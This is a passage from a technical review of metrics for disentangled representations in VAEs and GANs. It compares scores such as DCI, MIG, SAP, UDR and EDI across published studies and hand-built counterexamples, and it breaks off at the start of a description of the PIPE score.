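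Training statistics are a poor guide partly because most of the methods control the statistics of codes sampled at random from the encoder's output, while most people evaluate the encoder's means. Locatello and colleagues measured total correlation, which is 0 when the dimensions are independent, by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the codes of 10,000 images. As they raised the penalty strength in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, total correlation fell for the sampled codes, as intended, but rose substantially for the means. Cheng and colleagues' proof, covered in the section on MIG, explains how this can happen. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means, was the main exception. With the other methods, a stronger penalty can make the means more dependent while the training statistics improve.

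### Six models on one data set

Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, made a much smaller comparison, of the kind most papers contain. For a disentanglement challenge at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they trained six methods on the crude rendered version of MPI3D. The only method not mentioned so far is InfoVAE, another variant of the VAE. All six started from the same pretrained autoencoder, had 20 code dimensions and ran with one setting each.

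| Method | DCI | FactorVAE score | SAP | MIG | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.392 | 0.458 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.646 |
| FactorVAE | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.136 | 0.203 | 0.577 |
| β-VAE | 0.373 | 0.501 | 0.135 | 0.212 | 0.517 |
| InfoVAE | 0.381 | 0.523 | 0.128 | 0.210 | 0.514 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.385 | 0.587 | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.358 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.359 | 0.584 | 0.111 | 0.163 | 0.340 |

Four of the six methods come first on at least one score. The FactorVAE score and IRS rank the methods in nearly opposite orders, with a Spearman correlation of −0.89. The correlation between MIG and DCI, one of the closest pairs in the larger study, is only 0.06.

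The table has no error margins, and many of the differences are tiny. All the DCI values lie within 0.033 of each other, so another seed could easily reorder them, and their near-zero correlation with MIG may be mostly noise. The reversal between the FactorVAE score and IRS looks more reliable. It comes mainly from the two DIP-VAE models, which have a far lower IRS than the others, and Locatello and colleagues found the same weakness in DIP-VAE-I over many more runs.

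To rank the methods, Abdi and colleagues divided each score by the highest value in its column and added up the results. β-TCVAE came first with 4.71 out of 5, and DIP-VAE-II came last with 4.02. But IRS has the most influence on this sum because it has the largest relative spread. Without IRS, β-TCVAE falls from first to fifth, so the winner depends on a score that agrees poorly with the rest.

The traversals did not support the ranking either. Abdi and colleagues judged that none of the six models was truly disentangled. DIP-VAE-II, which had the lowest summed score, left the fewest dimensions unused and had promising traversals compared with models that scored higher. The researchers concluded that all five scores were inadequate for evaluating disentanglement. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six models and a visual check, though their results do show that a table with one run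 per method is weak evidence for a ranking. They acknowledge that they searched few settings and that the challenge limited training to eight hours.

### How many labels the scores need

Most of the scores in Locatello and colleagues' study use 10,000 labelled examples or more. To check whether this is enough, they computed each score twice on different random samples and compared the two rankings of the models. The rankings were nearly the same with 10,000 examples but much less stable with 100. At the smaller size, the FactorVAE score and IRS gave the most stable rankings, followed by DCI disentanglement and MIG.

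The result for the FactorVAE score may make it look slightly better than it is. Each vote normally uses a batch of 64 images, so 100 votes would use 6,400 images. The FactorVAE score and IRS also need interventions, which are rarely possible with only 100 labelled photographs.

MIG has trouble with small samples. Orientation in dSprites has 40 values, and the library sorts each code dimension into 20 bins, which makes a table of 800 cells. With 100 images, at least 700 of those cells are empty, and chance alone makes every dimension appear to contain information about orientation, even those that contain none.

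Joshi and colleagues found similar limits in simulations with 50 to 5,000 samples. MIG returned no value with 50 samples, and both MIG and DCI disentanglement needed roughly 500 or more to give reliable estimates. Measures based on the plain correlation between factors and code dimensions were reliable at every sample size. A few hundred labels are much easier to collect than 10,000, but these simulations had only five dimensions, and a larger code with finer factors could need more.

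### Scores and later tasks

Many researchers expect later tasks to need fewer labelled examples when codes are disentangled. Locatello and colleagues tested this on the simplest such task, predicting the factor values from the code. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and averaged the accuracy over the factors.

On dSprites and its variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D, models with higher scores allowed more accurate predictions. The Modularity score was again the exception. The link was weaker or absent on other data sets, such as Cars3D.

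Where a score does correlate with accuracy, the correlation does not establish that disentanglement helps, because the task measures explicitness and several scores partly measure it too. If a code has lost a factor, as (s, constant) has, MIG and accuracy both fall, whether or not the remaining information is well separated. The Modularity score ignores missing factors, which may be why it did not correlate with accuracy. Locatello and colleagues raise the same concern about the correlations.

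To test whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed for learning, the researchers divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. A code that makes learning efficient should lose little accuracy with the smaller sample, so the ratio should be close to 1. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The clearest exception was on Shapes3D, where boosted trees learned better from 100 examples when the model had a higher MIG or DCI disentanglement score. A tree splits on one dimension at a time, so it may benefit more than a logistic regression when each factor has its own dimension.

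The ratio can favor a useless code over a good one. A code with 30% accuracy at both sample sizes gets a perfect 1, while one that improves from 60% to 90% gets only 0.67. Some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites had high ratios for this reason.

Locatello and colleagues urge caution about these negative results, since few of their models were well disentangled and predicting the factors does not require a separated code. Models trained with some labels might also behave differently. In the first version of their paper, they knew of no other work that convincingly showed a benefit from disentanglement. By 2020 they cited two examples from 2019. Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed to learn to solve visual puzzles that involve reasoning about the factors across several images. Locatello and other colleagues, working on fairness,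 used disentanglement to limit the influence of unrecorded sensitive attributes on predictions. Both benefits were specific to some notions of disentanglement, such as those behind DCI disentanglement and the FactorVAE score.

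## 2019 to 2024: testing the scores on representations built by hand

When two scores disagree about a trained network, we can't tell which is right, because nobody knows exactly how the network stores the factors. From 2019 on, several groups tested the scores without a network. They drew random factor values, used a formula to turn them into a code, and computed each metric from both. The formula determines whether the code is modular, compact or explicit, so a wrong result can only come from the score. The four example codes are small tests of this kind, and Joshi and colleagues later tested scores from identifiability theory the same way. These tests show that a score can fail, but not how often trained networks produce the codes on which it fails.

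### Six counterexamples

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke tested metrics on hand-built representations in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*. They required a metric to give a high score to every representation that has the property it measures, and a low score to every one that lacks it. A low score for a representation with the property is a false negative, and a high score for one without it is a false positive. They judged each metric only on its own property, which is modularity for the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement, and compactness for SAP and MIG.

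| Score | Code | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | each dimension copies one of two factors at random | 0.997 | false positive |
| FactorVAE score | three weighted sums of three factors | 1 | false positive |
| DCI disentanglement | importance 0.8 for one factor, 0.02 for each of ten others | 0.60 | false negative |
| DCI disentanglement | one clean dimension, one that carries almost nothing | 0.957 | false positive |
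| SAP | (v_1¹⁵, v_2¹⁵) | 0.32 | false negative |
| SAP | (v_1, v_1²⁵ + v_2²⁵, v_2) | 0.98 | false positive |

In the β-VAE example, z_1 equals v_1 for half of the images and v_2 for the rest. Similarly, z_2 switches between v_2 and v_3, and z_3 between v_1 and v_3. Fixing v_1 lowers the average differences in z_1 and z_3, while fixing v_2 lowers those in z_1 and z_2. Each factor affects a different pair of dimensions, so a linear classifier can identify the fixed factor even though every dimension mixes two factors.

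The code that gets a perfect FactorVAE score is

z_1 = 0.5v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.5v_3
z_2 = 0.4v_1 + 0.5v_2 + 0.5v_3
z_3 = 0.4v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.6v_3,

where the factors are independent Gaussians. With v_1 fixed, the variance of z_1 falls to 62% of its usual value and the other two fall to about 76%, so z_1 gets the vote. In the same way z_2 wins when v_2 is fixed and z_3 wins when v_3 is fixed, and every vote is correct. Yet v_1 accounts for only 38% of the variance of z_1, exactly as much as v_3 does. The FactorVAE score uses only which dimension comes first and ignores the margin. SAP would give this code 0.14.

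The DCI score is as low as 0.60 because many small shares add up to a large entropy. In base 11, the entropy of one share of 0.8 and ten shares of 0.02 is 0.40, most of it from the ten small shares. If the remaining 0.2 all belonged to one other factor, the score would be 0.79. DCI therefore penalizes a dimension more when the remaining importance is spread over many factors than when it belongs to one. This can matter with random forests, which rarely give an irrelevant dimension an importance of exactly zero.

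In the other DCI example, the first dimension has importances of 1 and 0 for the two factors, and the second has 0.01 and 0.09. The first dimension scores 1 and has 91% of the weight, so the second, which scores 0.53, hardly affects the overall score. The code's main fault is that it carries very little information about the second factor. DCI's informativeness score would show this, so the example is mainly an argument against reporting the disentanglement score alone.

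SAP fails because it fits straight lines. For a factor v spread evenly between −1 and 1, the R² between v and v¹⁵ is 93/289, or 0.32, although each determines the other exactly. In the last example, the middle dimension repeats both factors in a form that a straight line fits poorly. Sepliarskaia and colleagues report a SAP of 0.98 for this example. The R² formula gives 0.90, which is still far too high for a code that stores both factors twice.

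MIG is the only one of the five scores that passes both requirements. If each factor is in one dimension, the gap for that factor is close to its whole entropy, and if the gap is large, no other dimension can hold much of the factor. But this result only covers compactness. Any code with a single dimension is compact by the paper's definition, whatever factors it mixes, so the packed code gets a perfect MIG.

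The argument also assumes exact mutual information, whereas researchers usually estimate it by binning. If one sorts v and v¹⁵ into 20 equal-width bins each, 86% of the code's values fall in the two middle bins and MIG drops to about 0.37. The counterexample to SAP would therefore also be a counterexample to MIG as researchers usually compute it.

### 3CharM

Sepliarskaia and colleagues wanted one score for modularity, compactness and informativeness together. Their 3CharM, which Carbonneau and colleagues call DCIMIG, starts from the matrix of mutual information:

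1. Assign each code dimension to the factor about which it holds the most information.
2. Subtract the information it holds about the runner-up factor.
3. For each factor, keep the largest of these differences among its dimensions, or 0 if it has none.
4. Add up the results and divide by the total entropy of the factors.

Despite its aims, 3CharM does not penalise a lack of compactness. It keeps the best dimension for each factor and ignores the rest, so the duplicated code gets 1. So does the code (s, 4s+c, c), whose middle dimension mixes both factors. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores also give that code 1, while DCI disentanglement gives 0.5 and MIG gives 0. They disagree because they treat surplus dimensions differently. A surplus dimension may not matter to a user who can find the clean dimensions and discard the others, but it does matter to someone who has to interpret the whole code.

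3CharM correlated strongly with all the older scores on models trained on dSprites and Cars3D. The counterexamples show real faults in the older scores, but those faults seem to have had little effect on how these models ranked.

### From 36 trained models to none

Carbonneau and colleagues found much less agreement. They trained 36 β-VAEs on each of Cars3D and SmallNORB, one for each combination of six values of β, from 0.001 to 100, and six code lengths, from 2 to 64 dimensions. They then ranked each dataset's 36 models by every metric. Most of the Kendall correlations between the rankings were weak, and many were negative.

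This looks worse than Locatello and colleagues' result, but their models all had ten dimensions, while these varied more. A code with 2 dimensions cannot give each of five factors its own dimension, and one with 64 can easily encode the same factor in several dimensions, so modularity and compactness are more likely to differ. Carbonneau and colleagues declined to interpret the correlations because they did not know what the 36 models had learned. They then used codes defined by formulas, usually with eight independent factors, 20,000 samples and 100 repetitions.

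One test gradually replaces a perfect code with noise:

z = (1 − α)v + αn,

where n is uniform noise and α rises from 0 to 1. Explicitness should fall steadily, while a good measure of modularity or compactness should hold up for as long as any signal remains. At α = 1 most scores were near 0. The exceptions included DCI disentanglement and completeness with a lasso, which stayed above 0.3 because of the lasso's accidental weights. The Modularity score was also too high, because it rescales every dimension to its own maximum.

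At moderate noise levels, DCI and the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores held up well, but the scores based on mutual information dropped early because noise pushes values into neighbouring bins. This drop is arguably not a fault in MIG. Chen and colleagues divided the gap in mutual information by the factor's entropy, so their score is supposed to fall when a code loses information.

Another test mixes neighbours in a ring. Each dimension contains its own factor with weight 1 − α and the previous factor with weight α, until at α = 0.5 every dimension is an even blend of two. The β-VAE score stayed at 1 throughout. With eight factors, every factor affects a different pair of dimensions, and the classifier only has to recognise the pair. (It fails on the rotated code because two factors share the only pair there is.)

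The FactorVAE score was also too high. At α = 0.4, fixing a factor reduces the variance of its main dimension to 31% and that of the neighbouring dimension to 69%, so the vote is still always right. The two dimensions tie only at α = 0.5.

SAP and MIG decline with α, as they should, but both reach 0 at α = 0.5. They would also give 0 to a code in which every dimension mixed all eight factors equally. DCI distinguishes the two cases. If the importances follow the weights, an even blend of two of the eight factors has a disentanglement of 1 − log₈ 2, or 0.67, and only an even blend of all eight gets 0.

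### Angles, curves and missing labels

Carbonneau and colleagues tested codes that are modular but not compact. They stored four angles as cosines and sines, then stored plain factors two or four times. In the table, 1 is the best value for every score, including JEMMIG, which they rescaled and reversed.

| Score | (cos θ, sin θ) | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
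| Modularity score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI disentanglement, forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness, forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI disentanglement, lasso | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MIG-sup | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3CharM | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| JEMMIG | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MIG gives a score of 0 when an angle is encoded as its cosine and sine, as Ridgeway and Mozer had predicted. MIG-sup also penalizes this encoding, but for a different reason. Almost every sine value corresponds to two angles, so one dimension alone holds only about 70% of the information about the angle, and MIG-sup counts the missing information as if it were a lack of modularity.

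SAP's 0.6 is an accident of where the angle starts. As θ goes from 0 to 360°, a straight line fits the sine fairly well (R² = 0.61) and the cosine not at all, and SAP is the difference between the two R² values. If the code contained the cosine and sine of θ + 45° instead, both R² values would be 0.30 and SAP would be 0.

In the next test, the relation between each factor and its dimension changes from almost a straight line to a steep tangent curve. The code stays perfectly disentangled, since each dimension still increases with its own factor and depends on no other. SAP and the lasso's prediction accuracy fell, as expected of linear methods. The scores that sort values into bins also fell, because at the steepest setting ten bins of equal width would put 97% of the values into the middle two. Bins with equal numbers of samples would avoid this, since they depend only on the order of the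 values.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) describes a similar failure. There the codes depend on the factors through a cosine, and MIG, SAP and both DCI scores stay below 1 even when the factors are independent and the code separates them perfectly.

Real data sets never record every factor, so Carbonneau and colleagues also took a perfect code for eight factors and hid some of the labels. Most scores did not change, but IRS, MIG-sup and the Modularity score fell. MIG-sup fell partly because of how it was implemented. Li and colleagues had meant it to average only over dimensions with meaningful information, which requires a threshold. Carbonneau and colleagues saw no practical way to set one, so they left it out.

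They also used random mixtures of the factors to check how many samples each score needs. Most scores came close to their final value with 1,000 samples, but forest-based DCI and the FactorVAE score could still be off by about 0.03 even with 10,000. That error is almost as large as the range of DCI values in Abdi and colleagues' table.

### Choosing a metric

Carbonneau and colleagues prefer DCI with a tuned random forest overall, and the only other metric they credit with measuring all three properties is JEMMIG. They do not accept that the Modularity score measures modularity. They also advise great caution with the scores that fix factors, partly because these scores produce no factor-code matrix to help diagnose problems with a model.

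They also advise researchers to:

- give modularity more weight than compactness
- measure the properties separately, because very different codes can have the same combined score
- report a score for every factor, since an average hides whether a model fails on one factor or is mediocre on all of them
- compute each score several times on the same model and test whether the differences are significant

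The tests support the advice well. But a forest handles all these formulas because each dimension depends on only one or two factors in a simple way, so the tests are weaker evidence about learned codes with thousands of dimensions, such as the raw pixels that scored 0.84 for disentanglement with a forest.

### Information that no single dimension holds

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz, 2023) pointed out two problems that the earlier tests had mostly missed. One is that a metric can match two factors to the same dimension (a "neuron" in the paper). For example, a model of pictures of blue and yellow squares and circles might have one neuron that is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the rest, and a second that is pure noise. The first neuron predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, so a metric can match both factors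 to it.

Now suppose the second neuron predicts shape with 70% accuracy. The code has improved, because one neuron now represents shape alone, but MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 and SAP from 0.25 to 0.15. Both scores fall because they measure the gap between the two neurons most informative about each factor, and the second neuron has narrowed that gap for shape.

Mahon and colleagues say that DCI falls too, but they used the average of disentanglement and completeness. On their figures, disentanglement alone rises from 0 to 0.17 if the importances are accuracies above chance. The example is therefore evidence against the compactness scores but not against existing metrics in general. Their diagrams do show that the situation occurs in trained networks. For instance, in a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D, object size and a colour factor had the same neuron as their best match.

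The other, more serious problem is that a pair of neurons can encode a factor that no single neuron encodes. Mahon and colleagues use the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the result, but together they determine it.

The example codes can be extended to show the effect by adding an unlabelled factor r, with values 0 to 3, to give the code (s, c, r, r+s), where the sum wraps around to 0 after 3. Neither of the last two dimensions alone contains any information about size, but subtracting r from r+s, with the same wraparound, recovers it exactly. The mutual information matrix has the same nonzero entries as for the separate code, so MIG is 1. This code is therefore also a counterexample to the claim that MIG detects every code that is not compact.

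Mahon and colleagues first match every factor to a different neuron, choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total mutual information. Then they compute two scores:

- **Single-neuron classification (SNC)** sorts the matched neuron's values into as many bins as the factor has values and measures how often the bin gives the right value. They rescale the accuracy so that guessing gives 0.
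- **Neuron knockout (NK)** trains a small neural network to predict the factor from all neurons, trains another without the matched neuron, and takes the difference in accuracy. If the information was only in the matched neuron, the drop is large.

On Shapes3D, a network that could use the whole code of a β-VAE recovered the factors with 99.8% accuracy. SNC was only 20%, and NK, the drop in accuracy when the matched neuron is removed, was just 8 percentage points. Mahon and colleagues conclude that much of the information is spread over several neurons in a nonlinear way. That is plausible, but NK would also be small if several neurons held plain copies of the same information, and it cannot distinguish copies from an exclusive-or. They also note that a code that stores each factor in a single neuron is fragile, because losing that neuron means losing the factor. A low NK is therefore a sign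 of fault tolerance as well as of entanglement.

### Combinations the model has never seen

As an independent check, Mahon and colleagues tested whether models can handle new combinations of familiar values, which disentanglement is supposed to help with. They removed one combination of size and shape from the training images, trained a model on the rest, and trained a classifier to identify size and shape from the model's codes. They then tested the classifier on the missing combination. If the model stores size and shape separately, the classifier should recognize both, because each appeared in other combinations during training.

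The models mostly failed. On Shapes3D, the classifier using the β-VAE's codes got both values right for 15% of the unseen combinations (after correcting for guessing), compared with nearly 100% when the test images were chosen at random. The best model, which was trained with some labels, reached 30%. On dSprites and MPI3D, almost every model scored close to 0, and so did a model trained with all the labels.

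The classifier may cause some of this failure. If it is never trained on a small square, it can learn that small objects are not squares, even from a code that separates size and shape perfectly. Mahon and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, and a linear classifier, which should be less able to learn such a rule, did even worse. Running the test on the true factor values would check this more directly.

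They then correlated each score with this accuracy, over six kinds of model on three data sets:

| Score | All data sets | Shapes3D only |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NK | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DCI completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| IRS | 0.11 | 0.67 |

SNC ranks first in both columns, but the evidence is thin. Twelve of the left column's 18 points come from data sets on which almost nothing worked, so that column partly reflects differences between data sets. The right column has only six points, so a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.98, and SNC's lead over completeness and MIG means little. NK ranks fifth of the seven scores in the right column. Mahon and colleagues expected it to predict less well than SNC, because redundant information lowers NK without making a factor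 harder to recognise.

### Does a new score settle the disagreement?

*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) proposed the Exclusivity Disentanglement Index (EDI) as a standard. Like DCI, EDI scores modularity, compactness and explicitness separately. It uses a small neural network instead of bins to estimate the mutual information between each dimension and each factor, then divides each estimate by the information the whole code contains about that factor. For each dimension or factor, EDI takes the largest of these values and subtracts the root mean square of the others.

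Avoiding bins is an improvement. In Carbonneau and colleagues' test with the tangent curve, EDI modularity and compactness stayed at 1. Julka and colleagues repeated the ring test with six factors, and EDI's explicitness dropped at α = 0.5 while DCI's barely changed. The drop is correct because an even blend loses some information when the number of factors is even. Raising every odd-numbered factor and lowering every even-numbered one by the same amount leaves the code unchanged.

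Other differences between EDI and the older scores are matters of convention. For a code with high compactness and low modularity, Julka and colleagues report 0.43 from EDI, 0.57 from DCI disentanglement and 0.75 from the Modularity score, and they treat EDI's lower score as an advantage. The three numbers closely match what the formulas give for three factors when one dimension holds two of them and another holds the third. All three metrics estimate the matrix correctly and differ only in how severely they penalise the mixed dimension, so no fact about the code determines which number is correct.

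The example codes show how much the newer scores differ from one another. The entries assume exact mutual information, and SNC and NK correct for guessing.

| Code | 3CharM | SNC | NK | EDI modularity | EDI compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (s, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Packed (4s+c, constant) | 0 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated (s+c, s−c) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

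EDI follows the same pattern as forest-based DCI and, like it, depends on code length. A factor with two copies has an EDI compactness of 0.42 in a four-dimensional code and 0.67 in a ten-dimensional one. SNC has two possible values for the packed code because the useful dimension, 4s + c, could be matched to either factor, and dividing it into four equal bins recovers size but not colour.

NK gives the rotated code 0.75 and the duplicated code 0, ranking them in the opposite order from the modularity scores. Without s+c, size can be guessed correctly from s−c only 7 times in 16, so removing either dimension of the rotated code greatly reduces accuracy. A high NK therefore shows that a code has little redundancy, which can also be true of an entangled code.

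On trained models, too, the new scores agree with each other no better than the older ones do. One can compute Kendall correlations from the averages that Mahon and colleagues published for their six models. SNC and NK have a correlation of 0.33 on dSprites, 0.60 on Shapes3D and 0.20 on MPI3D. For the older MIG and DCI disentanglement, the correlations are 0.87, 0.60 and about 0.97. Six models are too few for precise values, but SNC and NK clearly rank the models differently.

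Julka and colleagues ranked 45 models trained on Shapes3D. EDI correlated strongly with SAP, MIG-sup, 3CharM and the FactorVAE score, and perfectly with the Modularity score, which had been the outlier in Locatello and colleagues' study. MIG correlated negatively with everything except EDI compactness. DCI did not correlate with most of the other scores, including some it had agreed with elsewhere. Julka and colleagues suspect that DCI needed more tuning, so the disagreement may come from how they implemented it.

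Metrics can disagree even under a more exact definition. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) derives several metrics from the same logical definition of modularity, and they can rank imperfect codes differently. The definition determines which codes are perfect, but distance from perfection can be measured in many ways, and nearly every trained model is imperfect. New scores have corrected specific errors, such as those caused by binning or fitting straight lines, but so far each has added another ranking.

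## 2019 to 2023: ranking models without factor labels

All the scores covered so far need the true factor values. Someone who has these labels for a whole collection of images can train a network to predict the factors directly, and hardly needs a method that learns without labels. Such a method is needed when there are no labels, but then the scores can't be computed to find out which of several hundred trained models separated the factors. Locatello and colleagues' large study found that reconstruction error and other training statistics are not a reliable substitute.

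Labels also describe the data in only one way, though several may be right. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. If the labels use one scheme, a metric based on them penalises a model that has learned the other.

### Agreement between seeds

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues proposed comparing models with each other instead of with labels. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled codes are all alike, while entangled codes differ from each other. If several networks trained from different seeds learn the same dimensions, those dimensions probably represent the factors.

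The impossibility theorem rules out any method that uses the images alone, so UDR also relies on a bias in how VAEs train. Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius argued in 2019 that VAE training makes the decoder behave locally like principal component analysis. Each dimension then changes the image in a direction at right angles to the others, and factors end up in separate dimensions according to how strongly they affect the pixels. Networks trained on the same images should therefore learn the same separation, though the dimensions may differ in order or sign.

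UDR has four steps:

1. Train models with several settings, and with several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but a different seed.
3. Compare the two codes of each pair, dimension by dimension, and compute a similarity.
4. Give each model the median of its similarities.

For step 3, both models encode the same images. A lasso then predicts each dimension of one code from all dimensions of the other, and the absolute sizes of its weights fill a matrix R. (A second version uses Spearman correlations and performs about as well.) Taking absolute values makes a flipped sign harmless. The similarity of models i and j is

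UDR_ij = [Σ_a (max_b R_ab)² / Σ_b R_ab + Σ_b (max_a R_ab)² / Σ_a R_ab] / (d_i + d_j),

where a runs over the dimensions of one model and b over those of the other. A row or column with a single entry of 1 contributes 1, wherever the entry is, so the order of the dimensions doesn't matter. A row with two entries of 0.71 contributes only 0.35. The outer sums skip dead dimensions, which are those where the encoder's output stays within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 from the prior, and d_i and d_j count the dimensions that remain.

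The rotated code shows how much UDR depends on the assumption. If the matrix entries are plain correlations, two copies of the separate code score 1. When each seed rotates the two factors by its own random angle, a typical pair scores about 0.65, so UDR correctly ranks the separate code higher. But if every seed rotates them by the same 45 degrees, the rotated codes match perfectly and also score 1.

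### How well UDR agrees with the labelled scores

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, from six types of VAE with six settings, 50 seeds and three data sets. For dSprites and Shapes3D they reused models from Locatello and colleagues' study. They compared UDR's rankings with those of the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and DCI disentanglement:

| Comparison | Average Spearman correlation |
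|---|---|
| UDR, same setting only, with the four labelled scores | 0.54 |
| UDR, pairs from all settings, with the four labelled scores | 0.60 |
| The labelled scores with each other | 0.67 |

On average, UDR therefore agrees with the labelled scores almost as well as they agree with each other, but the agreement varies. For β-TCVAE models, the same-setting version correlated with MIG at 0.81 on Shapes3D but only 0.40 on dSprites. A rough ranking needs few comparisons. In one test, the correlation with the β-VAE score was 0.51 when each model was compared with five others and 0.61 when it was compared with 45.

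The largest disagreement between UDR and a labelled score was with DCI disentanglement, for β-VAEs on dSprites. Duan and colleagues inspected latent traversals and concluded that DCI was wrong. The papers that introduced SAP and MIG had also used traversals to conclude that older scores were wrong where they disagreed with the new ones.

UDR also correlated with results on two later tasks that used the codes. The correlation was 0.8 with the fairness of predictions made from the codes, and 0.56 with how quickly an agent learned to group coloured shapes. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps with the codes that had the highest UDR scores than with those that had the lowest.

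### When agreement misleads

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that UDR cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because no other model agrees with it. They call this the herd effect. UDR can also give entangled models high scores if they agree with each other. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023) point out in *DAVA* that networks with the same architecture share its biases and may therefore learn similar entangled codes. Researchers usually compare models with identical architectures, so agreement between seeds can't rule this out.

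Codes that have lost factors are a more practical problem. If the model trained from every seed encodes size but not colour, all the codes match and UDR is 1. Duan and colleagues knew that such models often score higher than complete ones, but chose not to penalise them. They suggested looking for the best model among those with a given number of live dimensions.

In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) optimised UDR without that precaution, using population-based training. In this method, many models train side by side, and the worst fifth regularly copy the weights of the best fifth, then continue with altered settings. Each member of the population was a group of five β-TCVAEs with different seeds, so that UDR could score it. The winning models consistently learned only the factors that change the most pixels, and then stopped improving.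 One of them had a UDR of 0.899, a MIG of 0.198 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.210.

Estermann and colleagues based a method on this failure. Once a model has learned the first factors, their program uses the code dimensions that encode them as substitute labels, keeps only the images on which those dimensions barely vary, and trains again. On dSprites, it learned the two position factors in the first round, scale in the second, and rotation and shape in the third. The program then trains a final model on the whole data set, using MIG computed from the substitute labels as the target.

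The final models' MIG and DCI disentanglement scores were close to those of a version trained with the true labels. However, the final dSprites model with published traversals represented only scale and position, as did its counterpart trained with true labels. Rotation and shape had been found during the rounds but were lost in the last step. A code that stores three of the five factors perfectly and omits the other two has a MIG of 0.6, which was high for dSprites at the time.

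### One model as the answer key for another

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, also looked for agreement, but measured it with an existing score. Their method, ModelCentrality, treats each model in turn as if it were the true source of the data:

1. Generate images from model j while holding one of its code dimensions fixed.
2. Encode these images with model i.
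3. Compute the FactorVAE score of model i, with the dimensions of model j as the factors.
4. Swap the roles of the two models and average the two results.
5. Select the model with the highest average over all its partners.

On 76 generative adversarial networks trained on dSprites, ModelCentrality correlated closely with all the metrics that use factor labels, while both versions of UDR were nearly uncorrelated with them. Lin and colleagues attribute UDR's poor result to its lasso regression, which needs a tuned penalty and captures only linear relations. That doesn't explain the equally poor result of the Spearman version, which doesn't use lasso. UDR's theoretical support comes from how VAEs train, so it may not apply to adversarial networks.

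The models that each method selected scored as follows on dSprites:

| Pool and selection | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-CR, UDR with lasso | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| InfoGAN-CR, ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| FactorVAE, UDR with lasso | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| FactorVAE, ModelCentrality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The advantage is clear for the adversarial networks but small for the VAEs, where UDR's choice has the higher MIG. Lin and colleagues also report that ModelCentrality's choice beat the average FactorVAE score of 0.88 for InfoGAN-CR models whose settings they had tuned with labels. That average covers 50 runs, so even a moderately good selection method should pick a model that beats it.

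ModelCentrality can also rate entangled models as matching, because the FactorVAE score uses only which dimension varies least and ignores by how much. Suppose several models each rotate two Gaussian factors by a random angle. Unless two models' rotations differ by almost exactly 45 degrees, fixing a dimension of one model always makes the nearest dimension of the other vary least, so nearly every pair appears to match perfectly.

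### Scores for a single model

The remaining proposals don't need a group of models. Do and Tran, whose RMIG and JEMMIG require factor labels, also defined several measures that use only the images and the encoder. The basic one is informativeness, I(x; z_i), the information that dimension z_i holds about the image x. Adding up informativeness would reward duplicates, so a second measure asks how much information would be lost without the dimension:

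I(x; z_i | the other dimensions) = I(x; z) − I(x; z without z_i).

A plain average of this quantity would penalize a model for unused dimensions. Do and Tran therefore average only the k highest values (SEPIN@k) or weight every dimension by its informativeness (WSEPIN). A variant, WINDIN, also subtracts information that dimensions share that does not come from the image. Another measure, MISJED, tests whether two dimensions are independent. Ordinary mutual information is lowest when both dimensions are pure noise, so MISJED adds a penalty for noise.

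Do and Tran still require a set of named concepts to check whether a dimension means anything to a person, and they don't present these measures as a replacement for labels. One of their criteria for a good metric is that it agrees with what people see in the pictures.

The PIPE score of Estermann and Wattenhofer tests the decoder instead. If each dimension holds one independent factor, swapping values between images should produce new combinations that still look like the data, such as the colour of one object with the size of another. The score measures this as follows:

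1. Encode and decode real images to get a set of reconstructions.
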